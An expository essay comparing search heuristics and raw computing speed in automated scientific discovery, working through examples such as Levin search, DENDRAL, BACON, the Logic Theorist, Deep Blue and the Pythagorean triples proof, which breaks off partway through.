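# Do better search heuristics or raw speed drive automated scientific discovery?

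## How search, knowledge and speed can be compared

Automated scientific discovery is the use of computer programs to find what scientists and mathematicians look for, such as laws that fit measurements, molecules with a useful property, proofs of theorems, and faster algorithms. Researchers have written such programs since the mid-1950s, when the Logic Theorist proved theorems from a symbolic logic textbook. Programmers wrote rules of thumb into the early programs by hand. Most recent programs rely on neural networks trained on large bodies of text and data.

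Computers became enormously faster over the same seventy years, which makes the record hard to interpret. A program may find a new proof today because it has better knowledge of where to look, because its hardware tries more possibilities, or because of how people chose the problem and wrote it down. Usually all of these have changed since the last attempt. Comparing their effects requires a description that fits every such program and a common unit for measuring knowledge and speed.

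### The parts of a search

A discovery program works through a search space, the set of candidates (laws, molecules, proofs, programs) that it can express and so could find. It has a method for choosing which candidate to try next and an evaluator that scores or checks each one. For example, a program looking for a formula that relates a planet's distance from the sun to the length of its year might search every formula of up to ten symbols from a fixed list. It might try short formulas before long ones, and its evaluator would compute how much each formula's predictions differ from astronomers' measurements. In theorem proving, the candidates are sequences of steps, and the evaluator checks that every step obeys the rules and that the last line is the theorem.

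Knowledge affects a search mainly by guiding the choice of the next candidate. A heuristic is a fallible rule, written by a person or learned from data, for deciding which candidates to try first or skip. Brute force means trying candidates in bulk with little or no such guidance. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) described human problem solving as "nothing more than varying mixtures of trial and error and selectivity". He traced the selectivity to feedback on the paths tried so far and to previous experience with similar problems. Such experience is one kind of prior knowledge, which here means anything known before the search starts that makes some candidates more likely than others.

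The time a search takes then comes down to a short formula:

time to success = (candidates tried × cost of each candidate) ÷ speed

The time a search takes depends on the number of candidates tried, the number of operations needed to produce and evaluate each one, and the number of operations the machine performs per second. Heuristics reduce the number of candidates, while faster machines perform more operations per second. "Raw speed" here means how many candidates a system can try in a given time, with the choice of candidates unchanged. A heuristic that takes long to compute adds operations for each candidate, so a rule that halves the number of candidates but doubles the operations for each saves no time. If testing one molecule takes a day at the laboratory bench, a faster processor barely changes the total time.

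### A safe with ten dials

Simon used the example of a safe to show how much guidance can shorten a search. The safe has ten dials, each with 100 settings, which makes 10^20 combinations. A burglar with no clues will try about half of them on average, which takes about 1.6 million years at a million tries a second. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time. Each dial then needs about 50 tries on average, so the whole safe needs about 500, which takes a little over eight minutes at one try a second.

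Because the clicks let the burglar solve each dial separately, an eleventh dial would add only 50 tries instead of multiplying the work by 100. To match the gain from the clicks with hardware alone, the burglar would need a machine 10^17 times as fast. Cruder feedback still helps a great deal. If the safe clicks only when both dials of a neighbouring pair are right, the burglar faces five pairs with 10,000 settings each and needs about 25,000 tries.

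Heuristics work only where the search space has a pattern that the searcher can detect. If a safe makes no sound and its combination was chosen at random, a clever burglar will do no better than any other, because a failed try gives no clue about which combination to try next.

Real problems lie between the silent safe and the clicking one, and Simon warned in a footnote that the safe may overstate the saving because it treats all arrangements as equally probable. In a more cautious example, two watchmakers each build watches with 1,000 parts. One builds stable units of ten parts, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart at every interruption. If the chance of interruption is one in a hundred at each part, Simon roughly estimates that the second watchmaker takes four thousand times as long. That factor is still large, but far smaller than 10^17. Feedback in research can also be false,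 like a click at the wrong number on the dial. For example, a proof attempt may look nearly finished but be a dead end.

### One bit for one doubling

We can convert between guidance and speed using universal search, or Levin search, a method that the mathematician Leonid Levin published in the early 1970s. Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, introduces it with two algorithms. If nobody knows which will solve a problem sooner, both can run side by side, each at half speed, until one finishes. This takes at most twice as long as running the better algorithm alone.

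Levin search extends the trick to all possible programs. There are infinitely many, so they cannot have equal shares of the computer's time. A program that is L bits long gets a share of 1/2^L: a ten-bit program gets 1/1,024 of the time, and every further bit halves the share. The evaluator checks whatever the programs produce and discards the wrong answers. If some program of L bits solves the problem in time t, the whole search therefore needs at most

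search time ≤ 2^L × t

where t, as Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, specifies, includes the time to check the answer. The method is only effective where checking is fast.

In logarithms to base 2, the right-hand side becomes L + log t. Doubling the machine's speed reduces this sum by one, and so does guidance that lets the searcher describe the solution in one bit fewer. One bit of good guidance is therefore worth one doubling of speed. Leonid Levin (2022) similarly notes in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* that every wasted bit in the description doubles the time.

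A search space of 2^40 has about 1.1 trillion candidates. A machine that tries a million a second tests them all in 12.7 days, and a machine a thousand times as fast needs about 18 minutes. Ten bits of guidance cut the space to 2^30 candidates, which the slower machine can also search in about 18 minutes. The faster machine with the same guidance needs about a second.

In larger spaces, a doubling of speed is still worth one bit of guidance, but the search needs more of either. The old machine would take 38 billion years to search a space of 2^80 candidates, and the faster one would take 38 million. Cutting the faster machine's time to 18 minutes would require another forty doublings of speed, roughly a trillionfold increase, or another forty bits of guidance. No one can buy a machine a trillion times faster, whereas the clicks in the safe provide about 56 bits at once. The case for heuristics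 rests on this arithmetic, but a searcher cannot count on a problem offering clues like those clicks.

Guidance can also have a negative value. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* uses a form of Levin search in which each program gets time in proportion to the probability the searcher assigns it in advance. A heuristic that raises the right program's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand saves ten bits. Because probabilities add up to one, favouring some candidates means neglecting others, and a heuristic that lowers the right program's probability by a factor of a thousand loses ten bits. Splitting the machine's time equally between the heuristic and unguided search limits the loss to a factor of two, or one bit.

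The same accounting applies to guidance that a system learns from data. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) proved that, for problems where an evaluator can check any answer, the logarithm of the largest speed-up from training equals the information that the training data share with the solution. Data that share ten bits with the solution can therefore make the search up to about a thousand times faster. Achille and Soatto add that a system under no pressure to be quick need not learn anything, since brute force would eventually find the solution.

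Universal search in its plain form is useless in practice. A solution program of only 125 characters has 1,000 bits, and there are 2^1000 possible programs of that length, a number with 302 digits. Hutter notes that researchers got working variants only by choosing the programming language carefully, reusing parts of earlier solutions and training on problems of rising difficulty. The choice of language matters because it affects the length of the solution. If the language has a ready-made command for the crucial operation, the solution is short and the search is quick. Whoever picked the language has then supplied many bits of guidance before the search began, and those bits may never appear in a report on the program's performance.

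### Three things called speed

"Speed" can mean faster steps, more machines working in parallel, or more total computation. A processor with faster steps finishes any calculation sooner. Additional machines help only if the work can be divided among them. Total computation is the number of operations performed, regardless of how many machines perform them or how long they take.

The distinction hardly matters for brute force. Achille and Soatto give the example of finding a secret string of n bits by trial. If a machine guesses the first k bits at random and works through the rest, each run is 2^k times shorter, but only one run in 2^k succeeds, so the total work stays at about 2^n. If 1,024 parallel machines each try a different value for the first ten bits, the search that took 12.7 days takes 18 minutes, with the same total computation.

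When each step needs the result of the one before it, a second machine can start on the next step early only by guessing that result. Extra machines can therefore reduce the number of rounds, but the number of machines needed grows exponentially with the number of steps combined into each round. Suppose each dial on the safe clicks at its right setting only when all the dials before it are already right. A burglar with 100 copies of the safe can try every setting of one dial at once and open it in ten rounds. Opening it in five rounds means trying the dials two at a time, which takes 10,000 copies, and opening it in one round takes 10^20. Faster machines shorten every round without this exponential growth.

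Most real searches mix parallel and serial computation. A thousand machines can try a thousand proofs at once, but the search cannot finish sooner than a single successful attempt takes. Similarly, many machines can share the work of one update to a neural network during training, but each update starts from the results of the last. If a tenth of a calculation must be done serially, unlimited machines can make the whole at most ten times faster. A claim that "more computation" produced a discovery is therefore incomplete without specifying whether the added computation was parallel or serial.

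### Where the exchange rate misleads

Guidance may itself require computation. *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) simulated a system that searches for the best program in a set of up to 2^20, or about a million. Each program proposes a successor, and the system moves to it if it has a better score. The score measures how many steps still separate a program from the best one. The search was very quick with these scores, because each doubling of the set added only a roughly constant number of steps. But Wang had calculated the scores beforehand, which took longer than trying every program in the set.

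Computation spent preparing guidance for a search may be wasted on one problem but worthwhile if the same guidance serves many. If the preparation takes as much computation as ten exhaustive searches, spreading it over a thousand similar problems adds only a hundredth of a search to each. A trained neural network stores the results of this kind of preparation on a very large scale. Anyone who credits a discovery to the network's "knowledge" therefore has to decide how to account for the computation used in training.

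The other difficulty is that the factor 2^L describes search without guidance, and nobody has proved that every hard problem must take that much work. Confident claims of this kind have a poor record. Levin recalls that in the 1950s the Soviet mathematician Sergey Yablonsky published a proof and took it to show that exhaustive search was unavoidable for a certain problem. Andrey Kolmogorov rejected the claim because the proof covered only one type of algorithm. Kolmogorov also challenged mathematicians over the common belief that the work of multiplying two numbers must grow with the square of the number of digits. Anatoly Karatsuba soon found a faster method, and Andrei Toom improved it until the work grew almost in proportion to the number of digits.

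An algorithm of this sort saves more bits as the problem grows, so no fixed increase in speed can match it. Levin suspects that good general methods of search exist, because human brains evolved for jumping in trees yet proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but concedes that part of this case is "just a feeling". It is still unknown whether every algorithm for the hardest class of search problems can be beaten tenfold on some infinite set of cases.

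### Three views, and why the answer matters

One view is that programs make discoveries because knowledge narrows their search. A rival view is that discoveries come from more and faster computation, and that hand-written heuristics help only a little and become unnecessary as hardware improves. A third view is that most of the credit belongs to the people who set up the problem, because they chose a search space, notation and evaluator that let an ordinary search reach the answer.

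Whether knowledge or raw speed drives discovery matters for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better successors, which are in turn better at building theirs. AI research is itself a search in which the candidates are training methods and programs, and the evaluator is often an expensive training run. If raw speed drives discovery, progress depends on chips and electricity, and AI systems can hasten it only as fast as somebody builds and powers the machines. If knowledge drives it, a system that learns ten more bits about where to look needs about a thousandth as many evaluations, with no new chips, and can use the savings to learn more. The gains from knowledge are also limited, because in a space of 2^40 equally likely candidates guidance can save at most forty bits, after which the first guess is right.

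If the set-up matters most, the pace of discovery depends on how well AI systems can take over choosing problems and tests from people. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, say that one bottleneck for self-improving systems is the closely related ability to predict which tasks or data will yield progress, before using computation on them.

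## The view that knowledge does the work: DENDRAL and BACON

Much of the case for knowledge rests on DENDRAL, a program for identifying unknown molecules that researchers at Stanford University began in 1965. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist, was helping NASA prepare to look for life on Mars and wanted a way to identify compounds that nobody had catalogued. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist, wanted a real scientific problem for studying how people form hypotheses. DENDRAL became their main evidence that a program's power comes much more from its specific facts and rules than from its general method of reasoning.

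### Plan, generate and test

A chemical formula gives the number of atoms of each element in a molecule but not their arrangement. Molecules with the same formula but different arrangements are called isomers. To tell them apart, chemists use a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules with a beam of electrons and records the masses of the fragments. DENDRAL searches the space of a formula's isomers for the one that best explains the recorded fragments.

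The core of the program is a generator that uses Lederberg's procedure to list every possible arrangement of a set of atoms exactly once, given how many bonds each atom can form. For large molecules, the list is far too long to check.

A planner therefore runs first and limits what the generator may produce. It contains rules for reading spectra, which the DENDRAL team worked out with expert chemists. One rule identifies ketones, molecules in which a carbon atom double-bonded to oxygen sits between two carbon chains. A ketone tends to break on one side or the other of this carbon-oxygen group, so its spectrum contains two fragments, each made of one chain plus the group. Because both fragments include the group, which has a mass of 28, their masses add up to the mass of the whole molecule plus 28. For example, 3-nonanone has a mass of 142, and its fragments have masses of 57 and 113, which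 add up to 170. If the planner finds this pair, together with strong peaks for the bare chains at 29 and 85, it restricts the generator to ketones with chains of those masses.

Finally, a tester predicts the spectrum of each remaining candidate and ranks the candidates by how well the predictions fit the measured spectrum. The formula of 3-nonanone has 1,936 possible structures. Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg reported in *On Generality and Problem Solving* (1971) that the planner left seven of them and the tester ranked the right one first.

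Amines, which contain nitrogen, were harder because they have many more isomers than ketones of the same size. For amines, the group added a second measurement, nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which can show how many methyl groups a molecule has. A methyl group is a carbon atom with three hydrogens at the end of a carbon chain. The table lists five of the amines that Feigenbaum and colleagues tested.

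| Amine | Carbon atoms | Possible isomers | Left after the mass spectrum | Left after the methyl count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-propyl | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| tri-n-pentyl | 15 | 124,906 | 40 | 1 |
| N-methyl-bis-2-ethylhexyl | 17 | 830,219 | 2,340 | 24 |
| n-octadecyl | 18 | 2,156,010 | 48,865 | 1 |
| N,N-dimethyl-n-octadecyl | 20 | 14,715,813 | 1,284,792 | 1 |

Identifying one of 14.7 million isomers takes 23.8 bits of information. For the largest amine, the mass spectrum supplied only 3.5 bits and the methyl count supplied the other 20.3. The count is so informative because this molecule has a long unbranched chain. Every branch would end in another methyl group, so a low count rules out all the branched candidates. The 17-carbon amine has branches, and 24 candidates remained for it.

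These bits came from measurements, so it is less obvious that knowledge narrowed the search. The rules turned the measurements into limits on the search before it began. Without the rules, a program could have used the same data only to test finished candidates, and would have had to generate up to 14.7 million of them. Feigenbaum and colleagues estimated that the specialised methods were up to 30,000 times as fast as the most general methods in the program, equivalent to about fifteen doublings of machine speed. The amine problems took about half a second each on average, while the ketones and ethers, for which the planner had weaker rules, took a few minutes.

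### Knowledge is power

In the 1960s many artificial intelligence researchers were looking for general reasoning methods that would work on any problem. But Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum (1969), in *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*, attributed DENDRAL's power largely to "the vast amount of chemical knowledge" that controlled its search. Feigenbaum later generalised this into the knowledge principle. As Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) put it in *DENDRAL*, a system performs well "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear", and even a simple method of inference is then enough. Human experts seem to fit the principle, since a chess master is unlikely to be an expert on mass spectra as well.

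The group's own experience qualifies the principle, because it showed that knowledge helps only if a program can apply it early and with little computation. In one failed design, the tester checked every partial structure while the generator was still building it. Each check was slow, and the program made too many of them. The theory of how molecules break was also most reliable about the ends of a molecule, but the generator started from the centre, so the best guidance came too late to remove many candidates.

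Raw speed mattered too. Lindsay and colleagues put the generator's efficiency first among their lessons, because even with good planning, how fast the program could list candidates often limited what it could solve. Few chemists used the program. If it left only a handful of candidates, the chemist could probably have solved the problem unaided, and if it left a thousand, the problem was still virtually unsolved.

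### How Meta-DENDRAL learned its rules

Writing chemical knowledge into DENDRAL took thousands of hours, so the group tried to automate the work. One program deduced the planning rules for a family of molecules from the general theory of mass spectrometry. The amine results in the table used rules that this program produced.

Meta-DENDRAL went further by learning rules from molecules with known structures and their spectra. *A Heuristic Programming Study of Theory Formation in Science* (Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg, 1971) describes its strategy as reasoning from data to plausible generalisations and then organising these into a theory. The program first worked out which breaks in each molecule could explain the peaks in its spectrum, then looked for features the breaking bonds shared. It might start with a rule that a certain kind of bond breaks, then add details about the neighbouring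 atoms as long as they improved the fit. Finally, it merged overlapping rules and removed those that predicted peaks missing from the spectra.

Meta-DENDRAL was itself a search program that generated candidate rules and evaluated them against known spectra. It also needed prior knowledge from people, who supplied a vocabulary of atoms and bonds and a rough theory of which breaks were possible.

### BACON's rules and Kepler's law

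DENDRAL's planning rules are useless outside chemistry, whereas BACON's rules don't refer to any particular subject. Pat Langley began BACON in the 1970s and developed it with Herbert Simon and Gary Bradshaw. It followed Simon's theory that scientific discovery is ordinary problem solving. Langley (2024) writes in *Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery* that, in this theory, a discoverer needs a starting point, operations that produce new candidates, heuristics that choose among them and a rule for when to stop.

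Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, give a reason for using such general rules. Scientists often find numerical laws early in the history of a field, before they know much about it, so there is little specialist knowledge to draw on. BACON therefore tests a weaker claim than Feigenbaum's, namely that a few general heuristics are enough for some discoveries. For laws that relate two quantities, it has three rules:

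- If a quantity is nearly constant, propose as a law that it always has this value.
- If two quantities rise together, compute their ratio.
- If one quantity rises as the other falls, compute their product.

The program applies the same rules to each new quantity as it did to the original measurements. In the table below, D is a planet's average distance from the sun and P is the time it takes to complete an orbit, both relative to the Earth's. The numbers are modern values for the six planets that Johannes Kepler knew.

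| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 0.999 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.457 | 0.324 | 3.088 | 1.000 |

D and P rise together, so BACON computes D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies D/P by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies them to get D³/P². The last column is constant to within about 0.2%, so the program stops. It has found Kepler's third law, published in 1619.

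### Forty-eight formulas

BACON reached the law after computing three new quantities. To judge how much its rules saved, we can list everything that a blind search of the same kind would have to try. If D and P can each have any whole-number exponent from −3 to 3, there are 49 combinations. One of them is trivial, because with both exponents at zero the result is always 1. The other 48 are:

| | P⁻³ | P⁻² | P⁻¹ | P⁰ | P¹ | P² | P³ |
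|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **D³** | D³/P³ | **D³/P²** | D³/P | D³ | D³P | D³P² | D³P³ |
| **D²** | D²/P³ | D²/P² | D²/P | D² | D²P | D²P² | D²P³ |
| **D¹** | D/P³ | D/P² | D/P | D | DP | DP² | DP³ |
| **D⁰** | 1/P³ | 1/P² | 1/P | – | P | P² | P³ |
| **D⁻¹** | 1/(DP³) | 1/(DP²) | 1/(DP) | 1/D | P/D | P²/D | P³/D |
| **D⁻²** | 1/(D²P³) | 1/(D²P²) | 1/(D²P) | 1/D² | P/D² | P²/D² | P³/D² |
| **D⁻³** | 1/(D³P³) | 1/(D³P²) | 1/(D³P) | 1/D³ | P/D³ | **P²/D³** | P³/D³ |

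Only D³/P² and its inverse are constant. The next closest to constant are D/P, D²/P and their inverses, which still change about fivefold between Mercury and Saturn. A search in random order would reach one of the two correct formulas after about 16 tries on average. BACON needs three, a reduction by a factor of about five, or 2.4 bits. But testing all 48 formulas on six planets takes at most a few thousand arithmetic operations, which a modern computer performs in microseconds, so the heuristics no longer matter on this problem.

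BACON saves much more search when a law has many variables. To find the law relating a gas's pressure, volume, temperature and amount, it first holds the amount and temperature fixed and finds that pressure times volume is constant. It then varies the amount, and finally the temperature. Nasim, Jiang and Xue explain in *Expediting Symbolic Regression for Science Using Scientific Approaches* that such controlled experiments help because the number of possible equations grows exponentially with the number of variables.

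Suppose a law is a product of powers of ten variables, again with exponents from −3 to 3. A blind search would have to cover about 282 million combinations. Adding one variable at a time, with 48 combinations to test in each of nine rounds, takes 432 tests, which reduces the search by about 19 bits. This is like the clicking safe, where the burglar could solve each dial separately. But the method requires holding the other variables fixed, which is impossible with planets.

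### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem for search, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997, seems to support the knowledge view in general. All search methods that never repeat a try perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems on a finite set of candidates, so a method that does better than another on some problems must do worse on others.

A small example with three candidates, A, B and C, shows why. Each candidate either works or fails, which gives eight possible problems, one for each pattern of successes and failures. Whichever candidate a searcher tries first, it works in four of the eight. After two tries any searcher has succeeded in six, and after three in seven. If A fails, that result doesn't help in choosing between B and C, because each works in two of the four remaining problems, so a carefully designed heuristic does no better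 here than alphabetical order.

If one method needs fewer tries than another, it is therefore because it better fits the problems it meets. Holders of the knowledge view can say that knowledge provides this fit. However, the theorem does not show that all methods are equally good in practice, because real problems are not an even sample of all possible ones. With a million candidates there are 2^1,000,000 patterns of success and failure, and programs shorter than 1,000 bits can describe fewer than 2^1,000 of them. Almost all the problems in the average therefore have no pattern to exploit. Scientific problems often have short laws as answers, which gives an advantage to methods that try simple formulas first.

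Such a preference for simple formulas is very general, so the theorem gives no special support to Feigenbaum's claim that the knowledge must be specific to a subject. It also does not settle whether the fit comes from experts or from a computer that has processed a lot of data. Because the theorem is about the number of tries rather than the time they take, it does not limit what a faster machine can gain.

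### Who chose the variables?

David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter made the best-known criticism of BACON in a 1992 paper, *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy*. They argued that finding the right way to represent a situation is a large part of the discovery, and that BACON's programmers had done that part in advance. The program received only a column of distances and a column of periods, whereas Kepler had to pick these two quantities out of everything astronomers had recorded or speculated about the planets and decide that they belonged together.

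The criticism looks serious when measured in bits. If Kepler had considered only twenty quantities, he would have had 190 pairs to choose from. Picking the right one would have been worth 7.6 bits, compared with the 2.4 bits that BACON's rules saved on the same problem.

Defenders of BACON can point to an experiment that Yulin Qin and Herbert Simon published in 1990. They gave 14 students the planetary data as two columns of numbers, without saying what the numbers measured, and recorded the students thinking aloud as they looked for a law. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came close. The students used heuristics similar to BACON's, and the successful ones showed no creative process beyond ordinary problem solving.

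The experiment is good evidence that BACON's search resembles what people do once they have the two columns. It does not refute the objection from Chalmers and colleagues, because the students also received the right variables. If anything, it strengthens that objection. Kepler had been looking for a rule behind the planets' distances since the 1590s and found this law only in 1618. If students can find it in one session, most of the difficulty must have been in something the experiment left out.

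BACON itself provides a better reply, though a partial one. When the program was used to study how mixing two liquids affects their temperature, its input included the names of the substances, which cannot appear in a formula. BACON assigned each substance a number calculated from the data: 1.0 for water, 0.0332 for mercury and 0.456 for ethyl alcohol. Physicists call this quantity specific heat. Langley and Zytkow count such new terms among the program's main strengths. But people had still chosen to vary the temperatures, masses and substances, and had chosen which values to try.

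Langley treats forming categories as another search, which other programs have carried out separately. This would answer the criticism if a single system could go from raw observations to categories and then to laws. Langley acknowledges that researchers have concentrated almost entirely on the separate parts and given little attention to combining them.

### BACON against a modern rival

The search for formulas that fit data is now called symbolic regression. PySR, a widely used program for this, maintains a population of formulas, randomly changes them, combines parts of different ones, and keeps those that fit well without being too long. It relies far more on computation than BACON did.

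Miller and Banerjee (2025), in *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*, rebuilt BACON and compared it with PySR. They generated data from known laws and added random errors of up to 4%. BACON's original method of combining results across experiments failed on almost any noisy data, so they let the program choose among competing formulas and average the results at each stage.

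On the ideal gas law, with 27 data points, the new version of BACON had about a tenth of PySR's error against the true values. On a form of Ohm's law, also with 27 points, it found the right formula with noisy data, whereas PySR found it only without noise. PySR did better on Black's law, which describes the mixing of liquids. With 81 points, it found the exact formula at every noise level, while BACON failed once the noise reached 2%.

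BACON's wins are weak evidence that old heuristics beat modern search. Miller and Banerjee counted a law as found if any combination of BACON's settings led to it, and they found those settings by trial and error, knowing which law they wanted. In another test, on a formula for shared birthdays, BACON was far more accurate than PySR, but it started with the general form of the answer and only had to find the coefficients. The data also suited BACON, since they covered every combination of three values for each variable. Miller and Banerjee suggest that averaging over this regular grid cancelled much of the noise.

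A comparison by Nasim and colleagues is more informative because it changes fewer things at once. They started with genetic programming, a kind of evolutionary search also used by PySR, and added BACON's practice of varying a few quantities while holding the rest fixed. Their program first evolves a formula with one free variable, then frees a second and extends the formula, and so on until the formula includes every variable. Its equations fit much better than those from genetic programming alone, on both clean and noisy data.

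The gain depends on having an experimenter or simulator that can supply the controlled measurements. When data are scarce, computation can partly substitute for them. AI Feynman, another program that Nasim and colleagues review, trains a neural network on the existing measurements and uses its predictions in place of new experiments.

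## The view that computation does the work: from early theorem provers to mass sampling

The best-known case for computation is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from the results of their own actions. Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". If he is right, the rules in DENDRAL and BACON were a temporary substitute for hardware that did not exist yet.

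### Sutton's argument

The argument rests on the falling price of computation. The computation available to a typical research project hardly changes while the project runs, so adding expert knowledge looks like the best way to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, much more computation becomes affordable. Sutton says that built-in knowledge always helps at first, but that progress then levels off and the breakthrough comes from researchers who scale up search and learning instead. Knowledge and computation need not conflict, but work on one takes time from the other, and hand-written knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make it harder to scale.

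Sutton gives four examples. In chess, deep search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. About twenty years later, programs that combined search with a learned estimate of who was winning succeeded at Go. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

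A Go program's estimate of who is winning is a heuristic, and Sutton approves of it because the program learned it by playing against itself. So the case for computation doesn't favour blind enumeration. Feigenbaum and Sutton could agree that a search needs good guidance, but they disagree about whether experts should write it or machines should learn it.

This view is weak where it claims that expert knowledge gets in the way. A rule saves the same ten bits on a fast machine as on a slow one, so cheaper hardware alone is no reason to drop it. Sutton's examples support the claim, but he chose them with hindsight and none is about scientific discovery. Cheaper computation also helps little when the search space grows exponentially. For DENDRAL's amines, going from 18 to 20 carbon atoms multiplied the number of isomers by 6.8. At that rate, a machine a thousand times as fast could list the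 isomers of molecules with only about seven more carbon atoms in the same time.

Sutton has since applied the argument to language models, which learn from text that people wrote. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Sutton argued that learning from human data is nearing its limits and that future systems should learn mainly from their own experience. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel later that year, Sutton said that language models use massive computation but also build in a lot of human knowledge. If systems that learn from experience overtake language models, those models will be one more case of the bitter lesson.

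### The Logic Theorist against Hao Wang

The first contest between human-like heuristics and systematic computation took place in the 1950s. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote a program called the Logic Theorist to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived mathematics from logic. The theorems concern statements built with words such as "not", "or" and "implies".

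The program works backwards from the theorem. It first tries to turn an axiom or earlier theorem into the new one by replacing letters with other expressions. For example, one axiom is that "p or p" implies p. Replacing p with "not p" shows that "not p or not p" implies "not p". *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not p or q", so "not p or not p" means "p implies not p", and the program has proved that if p implies not p, then p is false. If no replacement works, the program looks for an easier problem. To prove B, it can find a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and try to prove A.

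The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of Principia Mathematica. Newell, Shaw and Simon contrasted it with what they called the British Museum algorithm, which derives everything that follows from the axioms until it reaches the theorem. They estimated that automatic procedures of this kind would need thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45, which says that if "p or q" is false, then p is false.

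In *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*, Hao Wang (1960) reported a systematic program that proved the same theorem in about three seconds, including reading the input and printing the proof.

| | Logic Theorist on the JOHNNIAC | Hao Wang's program on the IBM 704 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 2.45 | proof after 12 minutes | proof after about 3 seconds |
| Theorem 2.31 | no proof after 23 minutes | proof after about 6 seconds |
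| First 52 theorems | 38 proofs | 52 proofs in under 5 minutes |

The program proved all 200-plus theorems in the book's first five chapters in about 37 minutes and spent less than three of those minutes on the proofs.

Wang's method writes each problem as two lists with an arrow between them. A line is true if, whenever everything on the left is true, at least one item on the right is true. The program removes one logical word at a time. For theorem 2.45 it needs four lines:

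1. not (P or Q) → not P
2. → not P, P or Q
3. P → P or Q
4. P → P, Q

Removing a "not" moves its contents to the other side of the arrow, and removing an "or" on the right leaves two separate items. The last line has no logical words left and has P on both sides, so both it and the theorem must be true. Some rules produce two lines, and both must be true for the theorem to hold. A statement with n logical words therefore produces at most 2^n final lines, and the program always finishes with either a proof or a counterexample.

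The IBM 704 was the faster machine, but both were vacuum-tube computers that came into use within about two years of each other. Excluding reading and printing, Wang's program proved theorem 2.45 in less than a quarter of a second, while the Logic Theorist took 12 minutes, nearly 3,000 times as long. Hardware of the same generation is unlikely to explain most of that gap. Faster hardware could not have closed it completely, because the Logic Theorist's methods cannot prove theorem 2.13. Moews and Shrager (2026) ran a repaired version of the original 1956 code on a modern computer in *Executable Archaeology*, and it proved 40 of the 52 theorems but not 2.13.

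The two systematic procedures differ even more from each other, since a thousand years is more than a hundred billion times as long as a quarter of a second. Wang's procedure was so much faster because it used results that Jacques Herbrand and Gerhard Gentzen had proved about logic in the 1930s. These show that a proof never needs a step more complicated than its conclusion, so the program can ignore all the detours that the British Museum algorithm would explore. The program therefore relies on knowledge, but this knowledge is general and doesn't come from how people look for proofs.

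Newell, Shaw and Simon also meant the Logic Theorist as a model of human problem solving, and such a model need not be fast. Hao Wang still thought that the comparison revealed "a fundamental inadequacy in their approach". He criticised them for arguing that heuristics were superior by comparing them with a particularly inefficient algorithm, and he found the word "heuristic" ambiguous and potentially misleading. He thought the question of how much such partial methods help should wait for areas with no efficient general algorithm, such as number theory.

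### Deep Blue's speed and chess knowledge

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won the rematch in 1997. Its designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, reported in 2002 that in the rematch it examined an average of 126 million positions a second in searches longer than a minute.

Even this speed is far too low for brute force. With about 35 legal moves in each position, there are about 3.4 × 10^18 ways to play the next twelve moves, counting both players' moves. Deep Blue would have needed about 850 years to examine them all. Programs avoid most of this work with an algorithm called alpha-beta search. Once it finds one reply that makes a move bad, it skips the other replies to that move. In the best case, the search takes about half a minute and gives exactly the same answer. The algorithm contains no chess knowledge,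 but it comes close to the best case only if the program usually tries strong moves first, which requires some.

Deep Blue used a lot of chess knowledge. It scored positions using about 8,000 features, and the grandmaster Joel Benjamin and others prepared opening moves for about 4,000 positions by hand. Between its two matches against Kasparov, the designers increased the number of special chess chips from 216 to 480 and the number of features from about 6,400 to over 8,000. Because both increased, we can't tell from the victory whether speed or knowledge made the difference. The victory supports Sutton's narrower point that massive search beat programs that relied on human understanding to avoid searching.

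### A proof of 200 terabytes

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, in which the squares of the smaller two add up to the square of the largest. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether it is possible to colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple has only one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that it is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. Their proof had five stages:

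1. They turned the problem into logic, with one true-or-false variable for the colour of each number and two constraints for each triple, "not all red" and "not all blue".
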